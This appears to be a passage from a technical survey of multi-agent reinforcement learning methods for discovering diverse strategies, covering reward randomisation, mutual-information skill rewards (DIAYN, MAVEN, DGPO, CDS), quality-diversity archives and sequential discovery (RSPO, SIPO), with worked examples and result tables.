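### Training on altered rewards

Tang and colleagues take another route. A strategy that is nearly unreachable under one reward may be easy to learn under another, so they change the reward during training and return to the original afterwards. Their algorithm, Reward-Randomized Policy Gradient, requires a reward of the form φ · w, where φ is a short list of features, such as "both agents caught the monster", and w gives the points for each. It then proceeds in four steps:

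1. Draw N sets of weights at random, with every weight inside a fixed range.
2. Train a separate joint policy with policy gradient on each altered game.
3. Play all of these joint policies in the original game and pick the one with the highest return.
4. Continue training that joint policy on the original reward.

The last step is necessary because a solution of an altered game may not be a solution of the original. The critic's estimates are initially based on the altered reward, so Tang and colleagues retrain the critic alone before updating the policy again.

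If each run of the stag hunt draws all four payoffs independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and also draws the starting probabilities uniformly, the chance that at least one of N runs ends with both agents hunting stag is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 0.6^N. That is 92% for five runs and 99.4% for ten. The original penalty does not appear in the formula because the agents never encounter it during this phase.

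The sampled games fall into four equally likely kinds. In the first, hunting stag earns a higher reward whatever the partner does, so both agents end up hunting stag from any starting point. In the second, the same is true of hare. The third has the structure of the stag hunt, but its threshold is equally likely to be above or below one half, so half of the runs end with both agents hunting stag. In the fourth, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner, as in the XOR game, so one ends up hunting stag and the other hare.

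These add up to a success rate of 3/8 per run, slightly lower than the theorem requires. The published proof uses only the direction in which the probabilities first move, so it counts some games of the fourth kind as successes. With small exact updates, the chance that all N runs fail should be 0.625^N instead of 0.6^N. The correction hardly matters in practice, since at least one of ten runs still succeeds 99.1% of the time.

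A more important assumption is that every payoff can vary freely around zero, which treats stag and hare alike. In a longer game with many strategies, no fixed share of the sampled rewards leads to the strategy the designer wants.

Tang and colleagues also tried a ten-round stag hunt with c = −50. Agents trained on the original reward took the hare every time and earned 20 between them. Two other pairs were trained on altered rewards and then scored in the original game. The pair that received 4 points for hunting the stag together and nothing otherwise earned 74.8 out of a possible 80. The pair rewarded only for choosing different animals scored −470. Altered rewards can produce terrible policies as well as good ones, so the algorithm evaluates all the policies before choosing one.

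### Monster-Hunt, Escalation and Agar.io

In Monster-Hunt, two agents move on a five-by-five grid with two apples and a monster that chases whichever agent is closer. An apple is worth 2 points. Catching the monster together earns each agent 5, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2. Tang and colleagues sampled new reward weights between −5 and 5 for these three events.

Different weights produced different strategies. With points only for apples, the agents avoided the monster. With weights of 5, 0 and 2, meeting the monster alone carried no penalty, and the agents often learned to walk to a corner together and wait for it. Sometimes the same weights led to a better strategy, in which the agents met first and then walked towards the monster. After the final training step, the full procedure found this better strategy in all three repetitions. Six alternatives, including plain policy gradient,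 parallel restarts, a shared reward and several exploration methods, earned clearly less.

The fix is simpler in Escalation, a game where two agents earn 1 point each for stepping together onto a lit square, after which a neighbouring square lights up. If only one agent steps on the lit square, it loses 0.9 points for every consecutive step they had cooperated so far, so an agent risks more by trusting its partner the longer they have cooperated. Training with this penalty set to zero produced the best strategy for the original game, without any further training.

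Agar.io is an online game in which players steer cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In Tang and colleagues' version, two learning agents hunt smaller, faster cells controlled by a script. The agents can surround these cells more easily by working together, but the larger agent can also eat its partner. An agent loses points for lost mass in the standard setting but not in the aggressive one. The altered rewards varied the bonus for eating the other agent and how much the two agents shared their rewards.

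| Training method | Standard setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-Randomized Policy Gradient | 4.3 | 8.9 |
| Its best policy before the final training step | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Parallel runs on the original reward, best one kept | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Novelty bonus | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| One run on the original reward | 1.1 | 3.6 |

The parallel runs directly test restarting, because they trained as many policies as Reward-Randomized Policy Gradient and differed from one another only in their random starts. In the aggressive setting, their policies almost never hunted together, while those from the randomised method did so about twice per episode. The novelty bonus, a reward for unfamiliar observations, did no better than restarting. But in the standard setting, the parallel runs cooperated nearly as often as the randomised method and earned only half a point less, so the trap there was much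 weaker.

Part of the 8.9 comes from a loophole in the scoring. In the aggressive setting, an agent scores for mass it eats and loses no points for mass it loses, so two agents can score repeatedly by feeding each other. One altered reward happened to produce a pair that took turns splitting into small cells for the partner to eat. The best final policy combined this trick with joint hunting. It differs from the strategy that ordinary training finds, but the size of the improvement reflects the scoring rule as much as cooperation.

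Tang and colleagues also tried to save effort by training a single network on all the altered rewards, with the current weights as an input. The network behaved almost identically whatever the weights were, so they needed separate policies to keep the strategies distinct.

### An agent that responds to its partner

The discarded policies can also serve as training partners, an idea that later research on Overcooked took much further. Tang and colleagues trained an adaptive agent against a randomly chosen policy in each episode. The agent had a memory but wasn't told which policy it faced, so it had to infer the partner's strategy from how it behaved.

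In Monster-Hunt, the agent trained with policies from four sets of weights and was tested with policies from four others. With a held-out partner that sought joint hunts, the agent made 20.9 joint catches per episode and ate 3.3 apples. With one that only ate apples, the agent made 2.7 joint catches and ate 13.6 apples. Results with the other two partners were erratic. With one that always walked towards the monster, the agent averaged 16.3 joint catches with a standard deviation of 19.2, so some repetitions must have gone far better than others.

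The Agar.io test was harder because the partner's type changed halfway through each episode. When a competitive partner became cooperative, the adaptive agent earned 2.5 in the second half, compared with 3.6 for the cooperative specialist and 1.1 for the competitive specialist. When a cooperative partner became competitive, the adaptive agent earned 0.7, close to the competitive specialist's 0.8, while the cooperative specialist lost 0.2.

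In the ten-round stag hunt, the agent adapted only partly to hand-written partners. It hunted stag in 9.3 rounds with a partner that always hunted stag, but also in 3.6 rounds with one that always took the hare. Tang and colleagues count this as successful adaptation. However, under the original payoffs, each stag choice with the hare-taking partner loses 51 points compared with taking the hare, far more than a successful stag hunt can earn.

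### What the features have to describe

Randomising rewards works only if someone can write down the right features. Tang and colleagues argue that this is usually possible, because designers tend to build rewards from a few objects or events. In the games above, the penalty that kept the agents from cooperating was one of the weights, or the designers added a weight for sharing rewards. If a task gives a reward only at the end, by a rule that nobody can break into parts, there is nothing to randomise.

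Even a complete list of rewarded events may not distinguish the strategies. In the corridor, the only rewarded event is getting past the other walker. Giving it a different positive weight changes the size of the reward but favours neither side, and a negative weight teaches the walkers to block each other. To produce left-keeping and right-keeping teams on purpose, the designer would have to add a feature for the side, which requires already knowing that the strategies differ in this way. The method is better suited to finding strategies that lead to different rewarded events than arbitrary conventions that lead to the same ones.

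### Partners trained with different reward shaping

Developers of cooperative agents often add *reward shaping*, small rewards for useful intermediate steps. Two developers may want the same result but reward different steps. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) prepare agents for partners trained with different shaping rewards by varying the weights on those rewards. All their Overcooked agents share the goal of delivering orders, but the weights on six extra rewards, for actions such as putting an ingredient in a pot or standing near the plates, vary between 0 and 10.

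They compared four ways of choosing ten sets of weights. The first draws them at random. The second uses a stratified grid, which divides each weight's range into ten equal parts and uses each part once. The third trains a small neural network on the results of 41 earlier runs and uses it to pick the most promising of 1,000 random candidates. The fourth gives a language model the same results and the game's code, and instructs it to propose weights that are both effective and varied.

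For each set, Powell and colleagues trained a small population with a bonus for varied behaviour, together with a best response to that population. The ten best responses then voted on every action. The test partners were ordinary MAPPO agents, each trained with randomly chosen weights that the voting agents had not seen. The scores count only the shared goal:

| Weights used in training | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
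|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Neural network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Random | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Same weights ten times | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Same weights, one best response | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |

Voting alone multiplied the score by 1.6 to 3.3, so varied weights should be compared with the row that used the same weights ten times. Random weights scored 27% to 51% higher than that row, and the better of the grid and the neural network scored 64% to 119% higher. The test partners used the same six features and range of weights as the training sets, so they were unfamiliar only in a limited sense. A partner rewarded for something else entirely could be harder to work with.

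More widely spread weights did not reliably give better agents. The random sets had the largest standard deviation, 3.2, but scored lowest of the four methods in two kitchens and second lowest in the third. The neural network's sets had the smallest standard deviation, 2.3, and ranked first or second in every kitchen. Powell and colleagues suggest that the network's weights made up for their narrow spread by training competent agents. Random draws can also land close together, and several of those in the study produced agents that played poorly throughout training.

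## Rewarding distinguishable strategies in the landmark task

Changing the reward weights cannot separate strategies that earn the same points for the same event, such as keeping left and keeping right in the corridor. The landmark task poses the same problem. *DGPO* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses two versions of it. In the easy version, a single agent starts in the centre and has to reach any one of four landmarks, so there are four optimal solutions. In the hard version, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding, and there are two optimal ways to do it.

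### A random code that the whole team sees

One way to link independent agents' choices is a random code z, which the training program draws at the start of each episode and shows to every agent. For two agents, the probability of a joint action becomes

π(a₁, a₂) = Σ p(z) π₁(a₁ | z) π₂(a₂ | z)

where the sum runs over the codes and p(z) is the probability of drawing code z. In the XOR game, suppose z is 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the first agent plays action z and the second plays the other action, the pair always succeeds and uses both solutions equally often. The agents don't have to communicate during the episode, since they could agree on a list of random codes in advance.

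However, using the code doesn't increase the pair's return, since always playing (1, 2) also earns 1. In *MAVEN*, Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) point out that all the codes could therefore collapse to the same joint behaviour.

The code is also private to the team. It lets the team hold several strategies, but a partner from another team can't rely on it to identify which one the team is using, because that partner may not see the code or may have learned to link it to a different landmark.

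### Paying for behaviour that reveals the code

To make agents use the code, training can reward them for behaving in ways that reveal it. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a widely used reward of this kind, and their method is known as DIAYN. It starts from the *mutual information* between the code Z and the visited state S, which measures how much seeing the state reduces the uncertainty about the code:

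I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = E[ log p(z | s) − log p(z) ]

H(Z) is the entropy of the code before anyone sees a state, and H(Z | S) is the entropy that remains afterwards. p(z | s) is the probability that the agent is following code z, given that it is in state s. Calculating this exactly would require knowing how often each code leads to each state, so DIAYN trains a second network, the *discriminator* q(z | s), to estimate it. The discriminator takes a state and outputs a probability for each code. It is easy to train because the program knows which code it drew.

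Putting the estimate in place of the true probability gives the reward for each step:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

The average of log q(z | s) is at most the average of log p(z | s), and the two are equal only if the discriminator's q(z | s) matches p(z | s) exactly. The average reward is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy. When different codes lead to different states, the discriminator predicts the code more accurately and the policy receives a higher reward.

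With four equally likely codes, −log p(z) is log 4, or about 1.39 in natural logarithms. Every episode starts at the centre, where the discriminator can do no better than give each code a probability of ¼, so the reward there is log ¼ + log 4 = 0. If each code leads to its own landmark, the discriminator can give the correct code a probability of 1 once the agent arrives, and the reward reaches log 4. If the agent uses only two landmarks, with two codes for each, the discriminator can do no better than give each of those two codes a probability of ½, and the reward reaches only log 2, or about 0.69.

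The term −log p(z) is constant here, but without it the reward would never be positive, and an agent that could end the episode early would do so. Eysenbach and colleagues also keep the codes equally likely throughout training. An earlier method learned how often to draw each code and drew the more distinctive ones more often. The others got too little practice to improve, and soon only a handful of codes remained in use.

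DIAYN also includes an entropy bonus, which makes each code's behaviour as random as possible while still recognisable. This pushes the codes further apart, because an agent moving randomly near another code's territory would sometimes stray into it.

Eysenbach and colleagues used no task reward. A simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. On several benchmarks, one of the learned behaviours happened to solve the task. But distinctive behaviours are not always useful. In a navigation test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025), none of the behaviours DIAYN learned reached the goal, because there were too many other distinct places to go.

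Mahajan and colleagues applied the idea to teams a year after DIAYN. Their method, MAVEN, adds a shared code and a mutual-information term to QMIX to improve exploration. Agents that randomise separately at every step rarely carry out a long joint plan, but a code that stays fixed for the whole episode lets them commit to one. In a ten-step matrix game, QMIX converged to a return of 10, while MAVEN reached the best possible return of 13.

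MAVEN also learns which code to draw, and it trains that choice on the task's return alone. If one code yields a higher return than the others, MAVEN can learn to draw only that one. The variety helps the team search for a good strategy, but it may not last once the team has found one.

### What a second strategy costs

If several solutions are equally good, a team can increase its diversity reward without lowering its return. The trade-off is harder when one solution is slightly worse. Suppose a team has two equally likely codes and knows two solutions, worth 10 and 9. Using the better solution for both codes gives a mean return of 10 and mutual information of 0, while using a different solution for each code gives a mean return of 9.5 and mutual information of log 2.

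Suppose the training objective is the return plus β times the mutual information, which we count once per episode. Using both solutions is better if

9.5 + β log 2 > 10

which requires β to exceed 0.5 / log 2, or about 0.72. If the task's designer doubled all its rewards, this threshold would double too, although the task would be the same.

If the second solution were worth 0, using it would lower the mean return by 5 points, and the diversity term would outweigh that loss only at a weight above about 7.2. A designer who wants to keep a solution worth 9 and reject one worth 0 therefore needs a weight between 0.72 and 7.2. That range depends on the returns of solutions that training has not yet found.

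A constraint avoids part of this guesswork. One option is to maximise diversity among policies that reach a minimum return, and another is to maximise return among sets of policies that reach a minimum diversity. If each code leads to a single solution, the different objectives select these pairs:

| Objective | Other solution worth 9 | Other solution worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Return + 0.5 × diversity | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
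| Return + 8 × diversity | 10 and 9 | 10 and 0 |
| Most diversity, with every return at least 9 | 10 and 9 | 10 and 10 |
| Most return, with diversity at least log 2 | 10 and 9 | 10 and 0 |

Only the minimum return gives the desired result in both cases, because a minimum diversity forces the team to adopt a second strategy even if every alternative is useless.

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents SMERL, a method that uses a minimum return. SMERL is meant to help a single agent cope with changes to its environment, such as an obstacle on its usual path. After a change, the agent tries each code for one episode and keeps the one that works best.

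SMERL first trains an ordinary agent to estimate the best possible return. It then adds a DIAYN reward with weight α, but only when the policy's return is within a margin ε of that estimate. This approximates the constraint but still requires choosing a weight. With solutions worth 10 and 9, α would have to exceed 0.72 for the second code to switch. A large α is much safer than a large β, though, because the bonus disappears when the return falls outside the margin.

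The policy receives the bonus only once its reward is high enough, and by then all the codes may lead to the same landmark. Moving a code to a different landmark would require passing through behaviour that gets little reward and no bonus. Chen and colleagues saw this in the landmark task, where SMERL only varied its behaviour around the solution it had already found.

### DGPO's nearest-rival measure

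DGPO, short for Diversity-Guided Policy Optimization, changes both the measure of diversity and the time at which it matters. Mutual information measures how distinguishable the codes are on average, so it can be fairly high even if some codes behave identically. DGPO instead compares each code with the one that is hardest to tell apart from it:

r = min log [ q(z | s) / (q(z | s) + q(z′ | s)) ]

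where the minimum is over all other codes z′. This reward is 0 if the discriminator rules out every other code, and log ½, about −0.69, if some other code is just as likely as the true one. The table compares the two rewards at the landmarks, assuming an accurate discriminator:

| Landmarks that the four codes use | DIAYN reward | DGPO reward |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | −0.69 |
| Two, with two codes each | 0.69 | −0.69 |
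| Three | 1.04 | −0.35 |
| Four | 1.39 | 0 |

Using two landmarks already earns half the maximum reward under DIAYN. DGPO's reward is no higher for two landmarks than for one, because every code still produces exactly the same behaviour as another code.

Chen and colleagues derive their reward as a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The bound is never positive, and the divergence is always at least zero, so the bound cannot guarantee that two strategies differ. A better justification for the reward is how it ranks outcomes.

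### DGPO's alternating constraints

DGPO uses a minimum diversity and a minimum return, and switches rewards on and off depending on which of them the policies currently meet:

1. If diversity is below its threshold, the agents train only on the diversity reward.
2. If diversity is high enough but the return is below its target, they train only on the task reward.
3. If both are high enough, they train on the sum of the two rewards.

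If diversity falls below its threshold while the return is above its target, the diversity reward counts twice and the task reward stays off.

At the start of training, the discriminator cannot tell the codes apart, so the diversity reward is log ½ and the task reward is off. The strategies for different codes have to become distinguishable before the task reward can draw them all to the same landmark. The landmark experiments used a diversity threshold of log 0.9, which the agents reach when the discriminator assigns the true code nine times the probability of its closest rival. Chen and colleagues set the target return 10% below the estimated return of a MAPPO team they train first.

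The two constraints belong to separate optimisation problems, and strictly speaking no algorithm can solve both at once. Chen and colleagues call the combined reward an approximation. In their experiments, the policies first became different enough, then reached the target return, and finally grew more diverse while their return stayed close to the target.

DGPO found all four solutions in the easy landmark task and both in the hard one, while MAPPO found one in each. With DIAYN's reward added to the task reward, agents found two of the four solutions in the easy task and often only one of the two in the hard task. SMERL never found more than one. Reward-Switching Policy Optimization (RSPO), which finds strategies one after another, also found all the solutions but took longer and got less reward.

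One likely reason for the simple sum's weak result is that mutual information gives little incentive to separate codes that behave almost alike. If one of two codes leads left 55% of the time and the other 45%, the mutual information is only 0.005, compared with 0.69 for complete separation. Meanwhile, the task reward pulls both codes towards whichever landmark the network already favours.

Chen and colleagues tested this by removing or replacing parts of DGPO in the hard task, this time with three codes for the two optimal solutions. Without the diversity constraint, the method found only one solution. When they replaced the nearest-rival measure with mutual information, two codes produced the same behaviour and the third produced a different one. The mutual information in such a case is about 0.64 out of a possible 1.10, which was high enough to remove the pressure for more diversity.

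These tests show that DGPO can keep several solutions in one network, but they don't show that DGPO is needed to find them. In the easy task, if ordinary training reached each landmark equally often, it would take about eight runs on average to see all four. DGPO's advantage there is that it needs only one run. The easy task has only one agent, so only the hard version tests whether a team can coordinate through the code.

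What counts as a different strategy is less clear in larger games. On a StarCraft map with three marines on each side, DGPO's first code produced a direct attack. With the second code, the marines alternately shot and retreated while drifting upwards, and with the third they did the same while drifting downwards. A discriminator can easily distinguish the last two by direction, but a player might call them one strategy. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that a slight difference in states is enough to make two behaviours distinguishable.

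A discriminator can also overfit and separate behaviours that look the same to people. For this reason, Chen and colleagues scored diversity in their experiments by comparing the agents' positions instead of relying on the discriminator. However, this measure also counts drifting up and drifting down as different.

### Making teammates differ from one another

A team can also use mutual information to divide up its work. *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CDS, which replaces the team's code with each agent's identity. Its reward is high if an agent's actions and observations reveal which team member it is. CDS multiplies this reward by a weight and adds it to the task reward.

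CDS also changes how agents share parameters. Each agent's Q-value is the sum of a part that all agents share and a part of its own. Training penalises the size of the individual part, so agents differ only where the benefit outweighs the penalty. In one test game, four agents start in a central room and collect dots from four surrounding rooms. The individual parts mattered most on the way to the rooms, when the agents had to split up. Once inside, the agents relied more on the shared part.

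In Google Research Football, the agents learned different roles within a single plan, with one passing, another scoring, and a third making threatening runs. They also divided roles within a single plan on a StarCraft map with six agents against 24 enemies, where one agent drew most of the enemies away and died while the rest of the team defeated a smaller group.

The hard landmark task shows why a reward for distinct teammates need not produce several team strategies. If each of the three agents always goes to its own landmark, the landmark identifies the agent, and the mutual information between agent and landmark is at its maximum, log 3, or about 1.10. If the team instead alternates equally between two assignments, with every agent changing landmark between them, each landmark receives two of the agents equally often, and the mutual information falls to log 1.5, or about 0.41. A reward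 based on this information is therefore higher for one fixed assignment than for alternating between two.

Rewarding behaviour that reveals a shared code instead makes the whole team's strategy vary, even if its members always behave alike. *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (2024) draws the same distinction between the information rewards in MAVEN, which link the code to the whole team's behaviour, and those in CDS, which link an agent's identity to its own behaviour. Like CDS, *R3DM* rewards differences between teammates, based on how well an agent's role predicts what it will do and observe next.

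Even for raising returns, the evidence for CDS is mixed. Fu and colleagues compared it with plain policy gradient, using a separate policy for each agent and no intrinsic reward. The table gives median win rates in six football scenarios, with the better of two versions of CDS in each:

| Scenario | Policy gradient | CDS |
|---|---|---|
| Three against one and a keeper | 90.2% | 83.6% |
| Counterattack, easy | 92.4% | 43.0% |
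| Counterattack, hard | 67.8% | 35.4% |
| Corner | 21.6% | 20.8% |
| Run, pass and shoot | 78.8% | 75.1% |
| Pass and shoot | 53.3% | 86.8% |

Policy gradient did best in five of the six scenarios, though the difference for corners is smaller than the variation between runs. Fu and colleagues suggest that it did badly in the pass-and-shoot scenario because rewards for moving the ball closer to the goal led it to a poor solution.

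This comparison does not isolate the diversity reward, since CDS also uses value decomposition. When Li and colleagues removed the diversity reward from CDS, it did worse in one football scenario and on one StarCraft map. They gave a reward only at the end of a football episode, whereas Fu and colleagues also rewarded intermediate progress. A bonus for distinct behaviour may be more useful when the task's own rewards are infrequent. Removing the penalty on individual differences also hurt performance in both tests, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that too much diversity interferes with cooperation.

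### An archive with a place for each behaviour

*Quality-diversity* methods avoid having to trade return against diversity in a single score. They keep an *archive* of many policies and let each policy compete only with others that behave similarly. In MAP-Elites, a standard version, the designer first chooses a *behaviour descriptor*, a short list of numbers that summarises an episode. The algorithm divides the range of possible descriptors into cells and then repeats four steps:

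1. Pick some policies from the archive.
2. Change them at random or combine them to make new ones.
3. Run each new policy to measure its return and its descriptor.
4. Put it in the matching cell if the cell is empty or holds a policy with a lower return.

A solution that scores 9 can survive alongside one that scores 10 if they belong to different cells, and nobody has to set a weight. But random changes are an inefficient way to find good policies for complicated tasks.

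In *Quality-Diversity for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) combine an archive of teams with an information reward in a method called MIQD. They tested it on four simulated robots, each controlled by two agents that move different joints. The descriptor is the share of time each foot touches the ground, so a hopping gait and an even walk fall into different cells of the archive.

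In each round, MIQD takes eight teams from the archive and picks a target descriptor. The critic estimates the value of a team's actions given that target, using a reward that adds the task reward to an estimate of the mutual information between the current state and actions and the target descriptor. Policy gradient can then move a team towards the target gait while improving its return. MIQD's targets describe the gait, whereas DIAYN's codes are arbitrary labels that gain meaning only during training.

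A descriptor for a whole episode gives little information about any one action, since a robot may walk evenly at first and hop later. MIQD therefore calculates descriptors over short stretches of an episode (50 steps in the experiments) and divides the information among the individual steps. This division is only approximate, because its derivation replaces a logarithm with its argument and later puts the logarithm back.

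The experiments used three measures. *Coverage* is the share of the archive's cells that contain a policy, *maximum fitness* is the best return in the archive, and the *QD-score* is the sum of all its returns. The QD-score can rise because the archive holds more kinds of behaviour or because it holds better policies, so a hundred policies with returns of 10 have the same QD-score as two hundred with returns of 5.

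MIQD did well on all three measures across the four robots, compared with four earlier archive methods adapted for teams. Its clearest lead was on the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, where it came first on every measure. Its archive there also covered the range of gaits more evenly, while the other methods' policies clustered in one part of the range. Without the information reward, MIQD covered fewer cells on both robots tested.

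One of the competing methods, QD-PG, rewards teams for reaching unfamiliar states. On the Walker robot, it filled about as many cells with different gaits as a method that used gradients only to raise returns, but its gaits earned lower returns, so its QD-score was lower.

As with reward randomisation, the designer has to know in advance which differences matter. An archive for the corridor would keep both conventions if its descriptor recorded which side the walkers pass on. If the descriptor recorded only how long they take, "both left" and "both right" would fall into the same cell, and the archive would keep only one of them.

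## Requiring new strategies to differ from old ones in StarCraft and football

In *sequential discovery*, the designer trains one policy and freezes it, then trains a second that has to solve the task differently, then a third that has to differ from both, and so on. This requires only a way to compare two policies, whereas an archive requires a description of the possible behaviours before the search starts.

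*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) used a simple version of this requirement to look for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of an ice hockey game. Ordinary training of a single attacker from 20 random starts produced only two kinds of goal, a snapshot from the left in nine runs and a backhand from the right in eleven. The researchers then gave no reward for a goal if an earlier policy had used the same type of shot from within 2 metres of the same spot. Two sequences of ten rounds produced both original kinds of goal and eight more.

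### One policy at a time or all at once

Let D be the distance between two policies and δ the smallest distance allowed. Round k of sequential discovery solves

maximise J(π), subject to D(π, πⱼ) ≥ δ for every frozen policy πⱼ

The alternative is to train the whole set of M policies simultaneously:

maximise J(π₁) + … + J(π_M), subject to D(πᵢ, πⱼ) ≥ δ for every pair

Training ten policies together imposes 45 constraints at once, one for each pair, while all ten policies keep changing. If the policies are trained one at a time, the tenth has to meet only nine constraints, and the earlier policies it has to differ from no longer change.

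However, sequential training cannot change the strategies it has already chosen. Suppose the possible strategies lie on a line from 0 to 2. The strategy at 1 has a return of 10, those at 0 and 2 have a return of 9, and all others have a return of 0. If two strategies must be at least 2 apart, simultaneous training can pick both ends, for a total return of 18. Sequential training picks the middle first, which leaves no other strategy far enough away, so its total is 10. If the required distance is only 1, sequential training can pick the middle and one end, for a total of 19.

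In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) prove that a sequence with threshold δ/2 has at least the total return of the best simultaneous set with threshold δ. If the sequence had a lower return, the strategy added in some round N would have to be worse than N strategies in the simultaneous set. Each of those N strategies must have been ruled out because it lay within δ/2 of one of the N − 1 frozen policies. At least two of them would then be within δ/2 of the same frozen policy and so less than δ apart, which the simultaneous set does not allow.

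The proof assumes that every round finds the best policy available, which neural network training cannot guarantee. In practice, sequential training may still work better because each round is easier. In a single-agent landmark task, sequential training found 3.5 of four landmarks on average, while simultaneous training found 2.0. With five landmarks, the averages were 4.5 and 2.2. Simultaneous training converged only when the agents explored very little. Sequential training needs less memory and lets the designer keep adding policies, but it takes longer because the rounds cannot run in parallel.

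### RSPO and the novelty of an episode

RSPO, the sequential method that also found every solution in the landmark task, comes from Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*. It judges each episode τ by how unlikely its actions would have been under a frozen policy πⱼ:

NLL(τ; πⱼ) = −Σ log πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over the steps of the episode, and NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. It is low if the frozen policy would probably have acted the same way. RSPO uses it as follows:

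1. Train a first policy on the task reward and freeze it.
2. Measure the average NLL of random play under the frozen policy, and multiply it by a constant α to get that policy's threshold.
3. Start a new policy and calculate the NLL of each of its episodes under every frozen policy.
4. If an episode reaches all the thresholds, train on its task reward. If it misses any, ignore the task reward and pay an intrinsic reward of −log πⱼ(a | s) for each action, using the frozen policies whose thresholds it missed.
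5. When the new policy has finished training, freeze it and return to step 2.

Suppose the first corridor team keeps left, with each walker stepping left 99% of the time. An episode where both go left has an NLL of 0.02, one where they block each other has 4.6, and one where both go right has 9.2. Walkers who choose sides at random average 4.6, so α = 0.5 gives a threshold of 2.3. In the second round, passing on the left falls below the threshold and no longer earns the point, but passing on the right still does. With a small intrinsic reward, each walker gains by going right more often from almost any starting point, and the second team learns to keep right.

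Zhou and colleagues used a switch instead of adding novelty to the return with a fixed weight because the NLL gives a reward at every step, which can outweigh the task's own rewards and lead to a policy that does not solve the original task. To prevent this, the designer would have to lower the weights gradually during training, with a separate weight for each frozen policy, and the estimates would become noisier as the number of frozen policies grew. With the switch, the intrinsic reward disappears by itself once every episode is novel enough.

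They tested this choice in Monster-Hunt and added a second intrinsic reward. It pays the agents for reaching situations where a network trained on a frozen policy's experience predicts the task reward badly. Over 20 rounds, RSPO found four types of strategy: eating apples, waiting for the monster in a corner, waiting for it at an edge, and chasing it together, which earns the most. A weighted sum found two of these, and RSPO without intrinsic rewards found one. Reward-Randomized Policy Gradient found only three, even with altered rewards.

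Zhou and colleagues also prove that RSPO can find M equally good strategies in M rounds, if each round finds an optimal policy and rewards are never negative. If rewards could be negative, agents could avoid a penalty by repeating an old strategy, because its task reward no longer counts. The proof does not cover strategies that are slightly worse than the best, and RSPO does not require a minimum return. On the simulated runner Half-Cheetah, the average return fell from 2,343 for the first policy to 1,194 for the fifth.

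In StarCraft, the researchers trained four policies with each method and counted the strategies they could tell apart by watching:

| Method | Two marines against one enemy | Two colossi against 64 enemies |
|---|---|---|
| RSPO | 4 | 4 |
| Simultaneous training with RSPO's novelty measure | 3 | 2 |
| Simultaneous training for varied trajectories | 1 | 3 |
| DIPG, a sequential method that compares visited states | 2 | 2 |
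| Ordinary training, restarted | 2 | 2 |

Six rounds on the harder map produced six strategies, with win rates from 84% to 100%. In one, one colossus blocked a mountain pass while the other fired from behind it. In another, both stood on a cliff and shot at distant enemies, which kept wandering below. Two of the six differed only in whether the colossi held the left or right side of the cliff, and a new partner would need to know which side to defend.

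Zhou and colleagues counted distinct strategies by eye because a standard diversity score had failed. The score compares action probabilities and has a maximum of 1. A set of restarted policies that all looked the same scored 0.981, and RSPO's policies scored 1.000. A unit that attacks and then moves looks much like one that moves and then attacks, even though their action probabilities differ at every step. RSPO's novelty measure also compares actions, so it too can rate similar-looking strategies as different.

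### Different actions, same states

Two teams can choose different actions at every step and still visit the same states. For example, both might wait in the corner of a grid where walking into a wall leaves an agent in place, with one team always choosing "stay" and the other always choosing "up", into the wall. If the first team's policy gives "stay" a probability of 96% and each of the four moves 1%, then 50 steps of pushing against the wall have a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of about 230 under that policy, compared with 2 for 50 steps of staying put. RSPO could therefore accept pushing against the wall as a new strategy.

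Fu and colleagues give a similar example from football, where a player far from the ball can act at random without affecting the attack. The problem grows with team size, because more players have nothing to do at any given moment.

Comparing actions can also miss real differences. In another of the paper's examples, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid from the top left to the bottom right. Two of its possible paths zigzag along the diagonal, and a third follows the edge. The zigzag paths meet at every second step and then take different turns, so their policies disagree in half of the states they visit. A zigzag policy and the edge policy may disagree only at the start, which is one eighth of the states. After that they never visit the same squares, and each policy's actions on squares it doesn't visit can match the other's. By this measure, the two zigzag paths differ more from each other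 than a zigzag path does from the edge path, even though they are more alike.

Fu and colleagues measure the distance between the states that two policies visit, not just whether the policies visit the same ones. Checking only for shared states would treat any two paths with no square in common as completely different, whether they run side by side or along opposite edges. On the grid, the total distance needed to move one path's squares onto the other's is 5.7 for the two zigzags and 11.3 for a zigzag and the path along the edge.

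### SIPO's distances and constraint

Their method, State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization (SIPO), trains policies in sequence and turns this distance into a reward for each state. The first version uses a radial basis function (RBF):

r(s) = −(1/H) E[ exp(−‖s − s′‖² / 2σ²) ]

H is the episode length, and the average runs over states s′ that the frozen policy visited. The penalty is largest when the new policy reaches states close to those, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks with distance.

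The second version trains a network f to score the new policy's states higher than the frozen policy's, while limiting how steeply the score can change between nearby states. The reward is (1/H)(f(s) − E[f(s′)]). The total reward estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one set of states must be moved to match the other.

SIPO then maximises

J(π) + Σ λⱼ (D(π, πⱼ) − δ)

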